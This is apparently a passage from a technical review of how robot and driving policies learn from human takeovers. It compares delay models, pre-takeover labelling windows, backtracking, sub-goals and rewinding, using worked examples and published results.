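To be useful for takeovers, $f$ has to describe the whole delay. An engineer can fit it using planted faults, with a separate density for each severity if there are enough faults. The mean delays of the stages add up, and so do their variances if the stages vary independently. Including the earlier stages therefore moves the density further back and widens it.

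Warnell and colleagues have some evidence that moving the signal back helps. Their trainers taught an agent to play the Atari game Bowling, and usually scored it only after seeing how many pins fell. The throw or spin that mattered had usually happened two to four seconds earlier. Nine people trained agents with the wide uniform density and eight with the gamma density, and the uniform density gave better results. This is unsurprising, because the gamma density puts only 0.6% of the credit on delays of two to four seconds, while the uniform density puts more than half there.

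This was a small comparison on one game, and it varied the assumed delay but not people's actual delays. It still resembles the problem of late takeovers, because the trainers waited for an outcome, much as supervisors wait to see whether an agent recovers.

A wide window, however, also gives credit to steps that had nothing to do with the score. At Bowling's rate of about 20 steps a second, the uniform density gives every step in its window about 1.3% of the credit. This does little harm in Bowling, because the player can change the ball's course only once after it starts rolling, so most of the actions that share the blame have no effect on the game. In six of nine cases, the trained agents played better than their trainers. Driving a car has no such idle period, because every movement of the wheel matters.

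A better estimate of the average delay doesn't remove this cost. The share that a step receives is roughly the height of the density multiplied by the length of the step, and a wide density is a low one. For a normal density whose mean is exactly right, the fault step gets about

$$\frac{0.4 \times \text{step length}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

With steps of 0.1 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds, the most likely step gets 8% of the blame. If the standard deviation is a full second, it gets 4%, and the other 96% goes to steps that may be blameless. A density narrower than the real spread of delays concentrates the blame on the wrong steps whenever a takeover comes unusually early or late, even though the result looks more decisive.

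TAMER can tolerate much of this because its trainers also reward good behavior. An innocent step that picks up some blame from one score can recover when the person later approves of the same action. TAMER also receives many scores. Warnell and colleagues typically collected around 1,000 in a 15-minute session. A takeover log contains far fewer marks, all of them negative. An engineer can't safely count every unmarked step as approved, since the supervisor may have missed something. Knox and Stone's algorithm makes no update when the person gives no feedback, because the person might not be paying attention.

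A density of this kind cannot handle a signal that comes before its cause. In a small study by Knierim and colleagues, one person played three Atari games while saying "yes" and "no" about both what had just happened and what was about to happen. Similarly, when a supervisor takes over because they expect a mistake, the credit formula would blame the steps before the takeover even if the agent had not yet made the mistake.

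### Fixed shifts, eligibility traces and continuous scores

Other methods do without a density. COACH ("Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans"), which Poole and Lee describe in their review, moves each score back by a fixed number of steps $d$ to allow for a human delay of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. It then spreads the score over still earlier steps with an eligibility trace, a running record of recent actions in which older ones gradually fade:

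$$e \leftarrow \lambda e + \nabla \log \pi(a_{t-d} \mid s_{t-d}), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha h e$$

The term $\nabla \log \pi$ is the change to the policy's parameters $\theta$ that would make the action at step $t-d$ more likely. The decay rate $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly old actions fade from the trace $e$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the update. A negative score $h$ makes all the actions in the trace less likely, especially the most recent ones. COACH keeps several traces with different decay rates, and either the trainer's choice or the size of the score determines which one is used.

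In the car example, a shift of 0.8 seconds is eight steps, so the trace ends at step 12 and the later, correct steps get no blame, which is an improvement on the gamma density. With $\lambda = 0.9$, about 72% of the blame goes to steps 1 to 12, where the car was still drifting, 25% to steps before the fault and 2.8% to the fault itself at step 0. Shortening the shift to 0.2 seconds would put the largest share on step 18, which was correct.

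Blame is always highest at the latest step in the trace, so it peaks in the right place only if the shift is correct. With a shift of 20 steps and $\lambda = 0$, all the blame would fall on step 0, but only because the delay in this example is known to be exactly 20 steps. If the supervisor had waited another half-second, the same settings would have put it all on step 5.

Deep COACH, a later version for image inputs, attaches the score to the last step of a stored window and uses the trace to carry it back to earlier steps. On a takeover log, that would give the largest share to whatever the agent did just before losing control. Poole and Lee report that Deep COACH learned better than COACH and Deep TAMER in the game Minecraft. But the three methods differ in much more than how they handle delay, so this isn't evidence that the approach would work for takeovers. DQN-TAMER, which combines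 Deep TAMER with ordinary reward, was tested with simulated scores. Simulation makes it easy to vary the delay, but Poole and Lee doubt that simulated scores behave like human ones.

In GUIDE, a more recent method, the person rates the agent continuously instead of pressing a key now and then. Such ratings could be a useful addition to a supervisor's takeover. If the rating began to fall at step 10 of the example, the engineer would know that the supervisor had noticed the drift a second before taking over, and would no longer have to guess how long the waiting and the hand movement took. The rating still wouldn't show when the fault began, because the supervisor had no reason to lower it during the first 0.8 seconds.

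## Labelling a fixed window before the takeover

Most systems that train on takeovers mark the last few steps before each takeover as suspect, without modelling the distribution of delays. The length of this window is usually the only number an engineer has to choose. Every step in the window gets the full label, so a longer window increases the total blame, whereas a density would divide a fixed total among the steps.

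### Expert Intervention Learning

In *Learning from Interventions* (2020), Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues built a training method on such a window and called it Expert Intervention Learning. The agent scores every available action with a learned cost $Q(s,a)$ and takes the cheapest. Training shapes the cost around a threshold $B$, and each step's label decides which constraint applies to it:

| Steps | Constraint on the cost | Loss |
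|---|---|---|
| The agent's steps before the window ("good enough") | $Q(s,a) \le B$ | $\max(0,\ Q(s,a) - B)$ |
| The agent's steps in the window ("bad") | $Q(s,a) > B$ | $\max(0,\ B - Q(s,a))$ |
| The supervisor's steps | $Q(s,a) < Q(s,a')$ for every other action $a'$ | $\sum_{a'} \max(0,\ Q(s,a) - Q(s,a'))$ |

The total loss is the first two rows plus $\lambda$ times the third. Spencer and colleagues set $B = 0$ and $\lambda = 1$. After each round they add the new steps to all the earlier ones and refit the cost. An engineer can also mark the supervisor's first few steps as bad while still training the agent to copy them, because the supervisor may be acting well in a state the agent should never have reached. Spencer and colleagues found this unnecessary with a skilled supervisor.

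As printed, the losses have no margin, so if every action costs exactly $B$, they are all zero and the agent learns nothing. An implementation needs a margin. For example, it could require good steps to cost at most $B-1$ and bad steps at least $B+1$, with a similar margin between the costs of the supervisor's action and the alternatives.

The letter $Q$ usually stands for a value function, but here the cost of one step is not tied to the cost of the next, so blame does not pass back to earlier steps. A step before the window can get a high cost only if it resembles steps inside a window, and its own "good" label pushes its cost down. The method has a proof that, over enough rounds, at least one of the learned policies gets close to the lowest loss that any single cost function could have achieved on the same data. But the labels define that loss, so if the window covers the wrong steps,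 the proof guarantees only a good fit to the wrong labels.

Spencer and colleagues labelled the last 15 steps before each takeover (about three meters of driving) as "bad", because the car plans 15 steps ahead. At every step it compares 64 paths of that length, takes the first step of the best-scoring one and plans again. It may therefore have been heading for a bad state for 15 steps before reaching it, which they judged to be much longer than a person's reaction time. The window allows for the time a mistake takes to show, but not for the time the supervisor takes to notice, wait and act. In the constructed example, the fault is at step 0 and the takeover at step 20, so the window covers steps 5 to 19. It misses the fault, which is labelled "good", and includes the six correct steps at the end.

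In simulation, the method learned to drive down a hallway and round a right turn from fewer steps than HG-DAgger, DAgger or behavior cloning. The simulated supervisor took over as soon as the car's action scored badly on a hand-tuned formula, so these results say little about slow reactions. (A later section covers how the method fares under long delays.) The researchers also had a person supervise a real car, one-tenth of full size, on a sharp right turn for 24 rounds of up to 70 steps:

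| Method | Expert steps until collision-free | Total steps until collision-free | Jerkiness | Mean distance to obstacles (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | more than 1,680 | more than 1,680 | 0.0090 | 0.341 |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 | 0.396 |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 | 0.437 |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 | 0.675 |

HG-DAgger stopped colliding sooner, with half as many steps in total, but training with the labels produced a smoother final policy, with 38% less jerk. The researchers attribute this to HG-DAgger learning mostly from abrupt recoveries, while their method also learns from the smooth driving that the supervisor did not interrupt. If they are right, much of the improvement comes from the "good" labels. They did not test good labels without bad ones, so the window's own contribution is unknown.

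One reviewer of the conference paper by Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues asked what happens when the window mislabels part of a run, and another pointed out that the right length may differ between experts. The researchers replied that a poorly chosen window makes the method degrade smoothly toward HG-DAgger. This is true at the extremes, when there is no window and every agent step is labelled good, or when the window is as long as the run and every agent step is labelled bad. The whole cost function can then shift up or down until it satisfies the bounds, leaving only the supervisor's actions to shape the agent's choices. It is not true when the window covers the wrong part of the run, because the cost function then has to separate two groups of steps that the labels have mixed up.

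Their closest test of bad labels used a simulated racing game and a supervisor whose scores for similar-looking states varied widely, so some good and some bad states got the wrong label. Expert Intervention Learning stopped improving early, but so did HG-DAgger, which does not label the agent's steps. Mislabelling therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

### Sirius and intervention-weighted regression

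A window can also decide what the agent should not copy. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, took this approach in Sirius, a system that trains a robot arm by behavior cloning on a growing log. Sirius sorts the log into four classes: human demonstrations, the supervisor's actions during takeovers, the robot's actions in the window before a takeover, and the robot's other actions. If a class $c$ makes up a share $P(c)$ of the log and the engineer wants it to have a share $P^*(c)$ of the training signal, each of its steps gets the weight

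$$w = \frac{P^*(c)}{P(c)}$$

Takeovers get half of the signal, demonstrations keep the share they have in the log, the window gets nothing, and the robot's other actions get the rest. For an invented log of 10,000 steps, the weights would be:

| Class | Steps | Share of the log | Target share | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 2,000 | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Takeovers | 1,000 | 10% | 50% | 5 |
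| Window before a takeover | 500 | 5% | 0% | 0 |
| Other robot actions | 6,500 | 65% | 30% | 0.46 |

A weight of zero removes the window from training, though Liu and colleagues describe this as down-weighting it. The targets also cannot be met if demonstrations make up more than half of the log, because the share left for the robot's other actions would be negative.

Sirius uses a window of 15 steps, or about two seconds, which was the average reaction time the researchers observed in their operator. Only one person supervised each task, so this window may not suit other operators.

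To test the window, they gave its steps the same weight as the robot's other actions and retrained on first-round data from two simulated tasks, fitting a nut onto a column and hanging a tool on a hook. Performance fell. This is direct evidence that a robot can do better by not copying its last two seconds before a takeover, but it doesn't show that those two seconds contained the fault. The result would be the same if the robot made its mistake before the window and then floundered until someone stepped in.

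The earlier paper *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2020) uses no window. Its method, intervention-weighted regression, draws half of the training examples from takeovers and half from everything else. The faulty steps stay in the second half, so the robot goes on copying them. In the invented log, the 500 steps before takeovers would supply 2.8% of the training signal. This is below their 5% share of the log only because takeovers now make up half of the examples.

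Even so, intervention-weighted regression raised the success rate on a simulated threading task from 58.0% to 87.3% over three rounds, while HG-DAgger, which discards all of the robot's steps, reached 75.3%. On a coffee-making task with three operators, intervention-weighted regression reached 87.5% and HG-DAgger 69.6%. On the threading task, intervention-weighted regression also reached 87.3% when Mandlekar and colleagues trained it on the log collected with HG-DAgger, so better data do not explain the gap. They argue that training on the robot's own steps keeps the new policy close to the old one, so that it still reaches the states where the operators took over and showed what to do.

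A window that removes too many of the robot's steps would lose some of this benefit. Sirius outperformed intervention-weighted regression on all four of its tasks, but it also preserved the demonstrations' share in training, so this comparison, unlike the retraining test, doesn't isolate the window's effect.

### Penalize, down-weight or drop

Every fixed window will mark some innocent steps, and the harm depends on what training does with them.

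**Dropping** a correct step removes one good example. In the constructed example, dropping steps 14 to 19 removes six examples of steering away from the kerb, but the supervisor's actions from step 20 onward provide similar ones. The loss is greater when a correct action, such as slowing down for a difficult junction, nearly always comes just before a takeover, because dropping could then remove almost every example of it. *DexHiL* (2026), a system for training robot hands, instead drops everything before the last takeover in a trial, so the supervisor's earlier corrections are lost along with the robot's mistakes.

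**Down-weighting** penalises harmless steps less, but it also penalises faults less. Parnichkun, Dailey and Yamashita (2022), in *ReIL*, train a robot to copy its own actions with a weight of 0.1 and the supervisor's with a weight of 1. They apply the lower weight to all of the robot's actions instead of using a window, objecting that Expert Intervention Learning relies on a hand-set number to judge the quality of each step. A low weight matters only where other data conflict with the step. If the fault at step 0 is the only example of its kind in the log, a flexible enough policy trained by cloning alone will copy it almost as readily at a weight of 0.1 as at 1.

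**Penalizing** does the most damage to innocent steps, because it pushes the policy away from a correct action. Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, penalize the 10 steps before each takeover. They train a vision-language-action model, which is a robot policy that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. For each action they compare the new policy $\pi$ with the version $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ from before the update:

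$$r = \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}$$

Training raises $r$ for desirable actions and lowers it for the 10 suspect ones. In the constructed example, the suspect steps would be 10 to 19, four of them drifting and six correct. Training would then discourage steering away from the kerb at step 19 and encourage the same movement by the supervisor at step 20, in almost the same state. Expert Intervention Learning can handle this conflict better, because every action near the kerb can have a cost above $B$ while steering away still has the lowest cost.

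Xia and colleagues also fill a quarter of each training batch with suspect steps, however rare they are in the log. In the invented log, that would raise their share from 5% to 25% and increase the effect of any wrong labels among them. The relabeling line in the published algorithm should run only at the first step of a takeover. If it ran at every step, it would mark all but the last of the supervisor's own actions as undesirable.

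Despite these risks, average success over four simulated tasks rose from 40.5% to 48%, while a Sirius-style reweighting of the same kind of data reached 39.5%. On a real robot that had to fit a square piece onto a stick, success over 20 trials rose from 65% to 85%. The methods differ in more than the penalty. Xia and colleagues also keep the new policy close to the old one, and they attribute the cloning methods' poor results to the lack of such a constraint. Robot arms may also suit short windows better than cars do, because a stuck arm often repeats the failing movement until someone takes over. This is worth checking in the log, because a much earlier mistake can also leave a robot stuck.

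When the delay is uncertain, dropping is the safest of the three treatments, but it doesn't discourage the fault or show the agent what to do instead.

### Windows that predict a takeover

Including steps that weren't at fault matters less when the window is used only to recognize that help is needed. *When, Where, and What to Correct* (Singh, Caniot and colleagues, 2026) leaves a robot's policy unchanged and adds a module that adjusts the robot's movements when a learned switch turns on. The switch is trained to recognize the five states before each human correction. The label means that a correction is about to begin, which is true of all five states regardless of which action was at fault.

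This switch turned on in all 10 runs without a human. A switch trained on states recorded during the corrections never turned on, because by then the person had already changed the situation. In the marker-insertion task, the first switch caught 17 of 36 corrections in held-out data. Across three tasks, the full system raised average success from 33.3% to 75.0%.

A switch of this kind also reproduces the supervisor's delay. In the constructed example, it would learn to turn on at step 15, long after the fault. *HELP* (2026) uses the shortest possible window, a single frame. It trains a takeover predictor on the camera image from the moment the operator gives the takeover command.

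### Choosing the length

Published lengths are a poor guide unless the number of steps per second comes with them.

| System | Window | Approximate duration | Use of the marked steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert Intervention Learning, by Spencer and colleagues | 15 steps | 3 seconds | Penalized |
| Sirius, by Liu and colleagues | 15 steps | 2 seconds | Dropped |
| Xia and colleagues | 10 steps | 0.5 seconds | Penalized |
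| Singh and colleagues | 5 steps | Not stated | Train a switch |
| *HELP* | 1 frame, at the takeover | – | Train a takeover predictor |

The three-second figure for Expert Intervention Learning is an estimate based on the researchers' remark that a few hundred steps took about a minute. The half-second figure for Xia and colleagues is based on the assumption that their robot acted 20 times a second, the rate at which they recorded demonstrations. At that rate, the 15 steps used in Sirius would last only 0.75 seconds.

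The constructed example shows the effect of choosing the wrong window length. The table below covers the 30 steps before the takeover, from step −10 to step 19, and assumes that every step outside the window is labelled "good". Step 0 and the drifting steps 1 to 13 are faulty, 14 steps in total.

| Window | Steps marked bad | Faulty steps marked | Correct steps marked | Faulty steps missed | Wrong labels |
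|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| 5 steps | 15 to 19 | 0 | 5 | 14 | 19 |
| 20 steps | 0 to 19 | 14 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 30 steps | −10 to 19 | 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| 14 steps, ending 6 steps early | 0 to 13 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 5-step window produces more wrong labels than having no window. Removing the 20-step window's six errors requires a second parameter, the gap between the end of the window and the takeover. This gap should match the time between the supervisor's decision and the takeover, which is 0.6 seconds in this example. The gap is useful when the agent often corrects itself at the last moment, but unnecessary when the agent keeps failing until the supervisor has control.

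For the start of the window, the engineer needs to know how often the agent was already in error at each distance from the takeover. Planted faults and replays provide this. Let $p_k$ be the share of takeovers in which the agent was in error $k$ steps earlier. Marking that step is worthwhile if

$$p_k > \frac{c_{\text{innocent}}}{c_{\text{innocent}} + c_{\text{fault}}}$$

where $c_{\text{innocent}}$ is the harm of marking a correct step and $c_{\text{fault}}$ is the harm of leaving a faulty one unmarked. These harms are a matter of judgment, but the treatment limits the plausible values. Dropping a correct step does little harm, so the threshold is low and the window can be long. Penalizing a correct step does much more, so the window should be shorter.

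Suppose that delays are normally distributed with a mean of 2.0 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds, that the agent acts 10 times a second, and that it stays in error from the fault until any correction at the end. The agent would already be in error 15 steps before the takeover in 84% of cases, 20 steps before in 50%, and 24 steps before in 21%. If missing a fault is four times as harmful as dropping a correct step, the threshold is 20% and the window should start 24 steps before the takeover. If penalizing a correct step is four times as harmful as missing a fault, the threshold is 80% and the window should start 15 steps before. A window equal to the average delay would miss the fault step in about half of takeovers.

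If delays differ by kind of fault, each kind should have its own window length. The window should also stop at the previous handback so that it never includes the supervisor's own steps.

The clearest sign that a window is too short is a fault that begins before it. To check for this, annotators can mark an interval in which each failure began, as they do in *FailPoint-X* (2026), a benchmark for training on takeovers. An interval is easier to defend than a single frame. If many of these intervals start before the window, the window needs to be longer. When a retrained agent still makes the same first mistake but has become worse at recovering from it, the window probably covers the recovery and misses the fault.

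When a window is too long, its earliest steps look like ordinary operation. An engineer can test this by training a classifier to tell marked steps from steps in runs without takeovers, then checking its accuracy at each distance from the takeover. Where the classifier does no better than chance, the label adds mostly noise. The window may also be too long if the policy gets worse at parts of the task that never needed a takeover.

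An overly long window is especially harmful when a method uses the most extreme step in it. *OopsieRecover* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026) turns a handful of human corrections into a score for how badly a robot is violating some rule, such as keeping a mug upright. The system intervenes when the score reaches a threshold, which is the lowest score at any step in the windows where the rule applied. Adding steps to a window can lower that threshold but never raise it, so one harmless early step with a low score could make the system interfere with normal operation.

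If a window shows signs of being both too short and too long, the delays vary too much for any single length. One alternative is to judge each piece of a run by its progress. *PACER* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) does this for a robot that takes computer motherboards apart. The operator labels each attempt after it ends, and the system does not learn to copy failed attempts. It keeps near misses and weights their actions partly by how far they moved the tool toward its target. The robot succeeded in 87 of 100 trials, compared with 54 for training without weights and 79 for a simpler, fixed weighting based on geometry. The approach requires knowing where the tool should end up, and an equivalent target is harder to define for a car in traffic.

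## Correcting the recorded actions around a takeover

Labelling a window of steps as bad discourages the agent from repeating them, but it doesn't show the agent what to do instead. In the constructed example, the log shows the supervisor steering away from the kerb from step 20 onward, but it contains no demonstration of holding the wheel straight at step 0. Several methods try to supply the missing demonstration by changing either the recorded actions or when the supervisor corrects.

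### Backtracking

Bi and colleagues, who wrote the unknown delay $k^*$ into their formulation, rewrite the log with a method they call backtracking. The system keeps the agent's last $M$ steps in a queue. When the supervisor takes over at step $t$, the system assumes that the agent's action $M$ steps earlier was right and replaces the later ones with a gradual transition from that action to the supervisor's first action. The states stay as recorded. The researchers don't say which kind of interpolation they used, or how large $M$ was. With a straight line, the new action $j$ steps before the takeover is

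$$\tilde{a}_{t-j} = a^*_t + \frac{j}{M}\,\big(a_{t-M} - a^*_t\big)$$

where $a^*_t$ is the supervisor's first action. The agent then copies the rewritten steps as if the supervisor had demonstrated them.

In the car example, 0 means a straight wheel, positive numbers steer toward the kerb and negative numbers steer away. Suppose the car steered +0.18 at step 0, when the right action was 0. It then held the wheel at 0 while it drifted, and the supervisor's first action, at step 20, was −0.42.

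| $M$ | Action assumed right | New label at step 0 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Step 10, in mid-drift | None | The fault stays uncorrected |
| 20 | Step 0, the fault | +0.18 | Steps 0 to 5 still steer toward the kerb |
| 21 | Step −1, on course | −0.02 | Step 0 is almost right, and the correction grows as the car drifts |
| 30 | Step −10, on course | −0.14 | Steps −9 to −1 steer away from the kerb for no reason |

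At $M = 21$ the method turns the fault into a nearly correct demonstration, which no window can do, but at $M = 20$ it presents the fault as good driving. The example also favors short queues, because the car steers wrongly at only one step. With a constant steering bias, every action since the fault is wrong, so any $M$ up to the length of the delay would start from a bad action.

The same $M$ applies to takeovers with different delays. If delays average 2.0 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.5, an engineer needs $M = 30$ to reach back past the fault in about 98% of takeovers. In a typical takeover, the correction will then also alter the labels of nine steps that came before the fault. The queue also starts empty after each handback. If the supervisor takes over again within $M$ steps, there is no earlier action to start from, and the engineer has to decide whether to shorten the interpolation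 or skip it.

Interpolating between two good actions can also produce a bad one, even if the delay is estimated perfectly. If the agent was about to pass an obstacle on the left and the supervisor steers right, the midpoint leads straight into the obstacle. In Bi and colleagues' simulated car, the brake is either on or off, so an interpolated value between the two has no meaning.

### Teaching a destination instead of an action

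Bi and colleagues' other idea is to teach the agent where to be a little later. They split the policy in two. The upper level looks at the current camera image and predicts a sub-goal, which is a summary, in numbers, of what the car should see $k$ steps from now. The lower level chooses the steering and braking to get there. (This $k$ is how far the agent looks ahead, not the delay $k^*$.)

Nobody records sub-goals, so the researchers take them from the log. Whatever the car saw at step $t+k$ becomes the sub-goal for step $t$. The upper level trains on the loss

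$$L = \left(\frac{e^{d_+}}{e^{d_+}+e^{d_-}}\right)^2$$

where $d_+$ is the distance from the predicted sub-goal to the one the car actually reached, and $d_-$ is the distance to one from a random moment. Minimizing $d_+$ alone would fail, because the network could give every image the same summary and have no error.

This helps with late takeovers if the car ends up in the same place whether or not the supervisor reacts promptly, because a late correction then spoils only the actions along the way. The assumption is more likely to hold when $k$ is large, because the supervisor has time to bring the car back. But a distant sub-goal is harder for the lower level to reach, which limits how large $k$ can be.

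In the constructed example, $k$ has to be large. With $k = 20$, the sub-goal for step 0 is the view from beside the kerb at step 20, so the upper level would learn to head there. If the supervisor needs a second to get the car back on course, $k$ has to be at least 30. Backtracking does not help because it changes the recorded actions but not the recorded states. Using both methods also gives the lower level some inconsistent examples, in which the rewritten action is not the one that led to the recorded destination.

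The researchers tested both ideas in CARLA, a driving simulator, with 80 other vehicles on the roads. The agent started from 30 minutes of recorded driving, about 7,200 frames, and then drove for 15 minutes in each round. They compared ordinary policies with sub-goal policies, and three ways of choosing the data: everything, only the supervisor's actions, or the supervisor's actions plus the backtracked steps. Sub-goals with backtracking let the car go longest and farthest without a takeover, and needed the least new data. But no variant kept the same $M$ steps with their original actions, so some of the benefit of backtracking may come from having more examples near takeovers.

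They also tried sub-goals 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 steps ahead, or 0.25 to 3.75 seconds at 4 frames a second. Five steps (1.25 seconds) worked best, while one step ($k = 1$) did about as well as a policy without sub-goals. They didn't vary the delay, as Zhu and colleagues later did, so the result doesn't establish 1.25 seconds as the right setting for any particular delay. The supervisor also combined a person and an automatic steering controller, so it is unclear how much human delay the data contained. In the constructed example, a sub-goal 1.25 seconds after the fault would still be in the middle of the drift.

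The researchers also tested backtracking on a real one-tenth-scale remote-controlled truck among pedestrians. The truck needed fewer takeovers as training went on, but the researchers did not run another method for comparison.

### Taking the new labels from a later policy

A newer method gets the replacement actions from the agent itself, after more training. Li, Della Santina and Kober (2026), in *Old Experience, New Lessons*, observe that a policy trained on later corrections may act well in situations that an earlier version handled badly. They therefore run the later versions on the old recorded states and use the newest version's actions as labels, including for steps before takeovers.

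They accept a new label only if at least 10 later versions of the policy roughly agree on it. Training then makes all acceptable actions more likely, instead of teaching the agent to copy the label exactly. An action is acceptable if it is at least as close to the new label as the old action was. If a later policy would steer 0 at step 0 of the example, where the car steered +0.18, the acceptable range is −0.18 to +0.18.

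Removing either precaution greatly reduced success on a simulated task of fitting a nut onto a peg. The success rate was 96.3% with both, 31.4% without the agreement test and 59.4% when the agent had to match the labels almost exactly. On a real robot picking tomatoes, the full method succeeded in 80% of 20 trials, compared with 60% without the new labels and 40% for a version that also discarded stretches only partly under human control.

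None of this tests late takeovers directly, because the simulations used a computed supervisor that took over as soon as the robot's action differed too much from the supervisor's. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that a label can pass the agreement test and still be wrong. If no correction ever covers the state at step 0, every later version of the policy may keep steering toward the kerb there, and the test would accept that action as the label.

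### Carrying a correction forward

*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) extends corrections to predicted future steps. The system predicts where the car will go over the next 10 steps (one second) if it repeats its current action, and draws the path on the supervisor's screen. The supervisor takes over if the path leads to a crash or off the road.

At each step of the takeover, the algorithm records the supervisor's action $a_h$ and samples the action $a_n$ that the agent would have taken. It then predicts the next $L$ states the agent would have reached by repeating $a_n$. For the current state and each predicted one, it stores a preference: $a_h$ is better than $a_n$. The policy $\pi$ trains on the loss

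$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi(a_h \mid \tilde{s}) - \beta \log \pi(a_n \mid \tilde{s})\big)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(a_h \mid s)\big]$$

The first average is over the stored preferences, where $\tilde{s}$ is a current or predicted state. It falls as the policy makes the supervisor's action more likely relative to its own action. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number to between 0 and 1, and $\beta$, which the researchers set to 0.1, controls how sharply the loss responds. The second average is ordinary behavior cloning on the states where the supervisor actually acted.

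The weak point is that the supervisor chose $a_h$ for the current state only. A touch of the wheel that is right now may be too gentle four steps closer to the kerb. A small $L$ therefore covers few of the dangerous states, and a large $L$ fills the data with stale advice. Cai and colleagues express this as a bound on how much worse the agent's policy $\pi_n$ is than the human's policy $\pi_h$, with $J$ standing for expected total reward:

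$$J(\pi_h) - J(\pi_n) = O\big(\sqrt{\epsilon + \delta_{\text{pref}}} + \delta_{\text{dist}}\big)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the error remaining after training. The term $\delta_{\text{pref}}$ measures how wrong the preferences are and tends to grow with $L$, while $\delta_{\text{dist}}$ measures how much the states in the data differ from those the agent visits and tends to shrink as $L$ grows. The bound describes this trade-off but doesn't give a value for $L$. The full version also has a term that remains even with perfect labels. A smaller $\beta$ reduces that term but magnifies the effect of training and label errors.

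In the driving experiments the best value was $L = 4$, or 0.4 seconds, and success fell with longer horizons. The table compares the method with Proxy Value Propagation, which learns values from takeovers and was the most successful alternative in every experiment.

| Task | Supervisor | Predictive Preference Learning | Supervisor's steps / all steps | Best alternative | Supervisor's steps / all steps |
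|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | People | 76% | 2,900 / 10,000 | 46% | 4,900 / 10,000 |
| Driving | Trained policy | 80% | 1,200 / 6,000 | 56% | 2,500 / 10,000 |
| Wiping a table | Trained policy | 80% | 200 / 2,000 | 58% | 2,300 / 4,000 |
| Fitting a nut | Trained policy | 51% | 48,000 / 200,000 | 35% | 49,000 / 200,000 |

All of this was in simulation, and only five people took part. With a trained policy as the supervisor in the driving task, success was 81% with the full loss, 42% with the cloning term alone and 4% with the preference term alone. The predictions don't have to be very accurate, since a simple model that moved only the agent's own car and treated other traffic as stationary gave 78%.

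Expert Intervention Learning reached only 11% in the driving task when a trained policy supervised. That policy took over in response to predicted trouble, so the low result may be because many of the steps in the window labeled bad were harmless.

Predictive Preference Learning does not label the earlier fault. In the constructed example, it would add preferences for step 20 and the four predicted states after it, but none for step 0. The car is already steering away from the kerb by step 20, so these preferences would only train the agent to steer harder.

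The preview could help with the fault because it can shorten the time a mistake takes to become visible. If the display refreshed at step 0, it would show the car repeating its turn toward the kerb for a full second, and the supervisor could react at once. But the display refreshes only once a second, so the refresh may come at step 1 instead, when it would show a gentle drift that is easier to miss.

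### Early corrections on a real robot

*Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) extends the preview to a real robot arm. The operator wears a headset that draws the arm's next 1.5 seconds of planned movement in the workspace, and takes over if the plan looks wrong. The policy keeps planning during the takeover, so the system can pair each rejected plan with what the operator did over the next 1.5 seconds from the same state. This avoids the stale advice in Cai and colleagues' method, but it covers only states that the robot actually reached.

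The researchers collected early corrections with the headset and late ones without it, and trained on each in two ways. The averages below, calculated from their results on four tasks with 25 trials each, show that the value of an early correction depends on the training method:

| Training method | Late corrections | Early corrections | Mixture of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning the operator's actions | 37% | 40% | 52% |
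| Preferring them to the rejected plans | 31% | 54% | 12% |

Early corrections made little difference on average with cloning. They helped on every task with preference training, but mixing in late corrections made the results far worse, and the experiments don't show why. An engineer whose log contains both early and late corrections has reason to be wary of preference training, since cloning a mixture did almost as well as the best result in the table.

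Robot policies trained on late corrections also often made recovery movements when nothing had gone wrong, about ten times as frequently as policies trained on early corrections.

### Rewinding before correcting

If the supervisor can go back to the moment of the mistake, a single correction shows both where the agent went wrong and what it should have done. Going back is easy in a simulator. In *Let's Do the Time Warp Again*, Burn, Crabbe and Hwa (2021) let people pause an agent learning the arcade game Frogger, step back through up to 50 recent states and take control from any of them. The system restored both the game and what the agent had learned by that point.

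Forty-nine students, most of whom knew nothing about reinforcement learning, each spent up to 10 minutes teaching an agent. After further training alone, these agents averaged a reward of 40.96, compared with 26.38 for agents without a teacher. Agents taught by already-trained programs scored between 41.78 and 44.80. The experiment shows that human teaching with rewinding works, but not how much the rewinding contributed, because no group of people taught without it.

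A real robot can retrace its movements, but the objects around it stay where they are. In *Genie Centurion*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) give the operator a button that drives the robot backward through its last three seconds. Their test on assembling a sandwich suggests that rewinding is not always the better choice. The scores are the share of the task's steps that the robot completed after training:

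| Operator's response | Policy that started at 20% success | Policy that started at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| Takes over directly | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Rewinds first | 0.50 | 0.91 |

According to the researchers, a weak policy often gets into trouble and needs to learn how to recover, while a strong one gains more from examples of getting it right the first time. Three seconds would cover the two-second delay in the constructed example, but not the long waits of someone supervising a slow robot.

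The operator also has to judge how far back to go. *ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) leaves this to the system, which compares each run with expert demonstrations and raises an alarm when they differ too much. It then returns the robot to the latest step at which the difference was no more than a fifth of its value at the alarm. On four real tasks, success rose by an average of 25.9% over three rounds, more than four times the improvement with Sirius. The gains were smaller without the rewinding.

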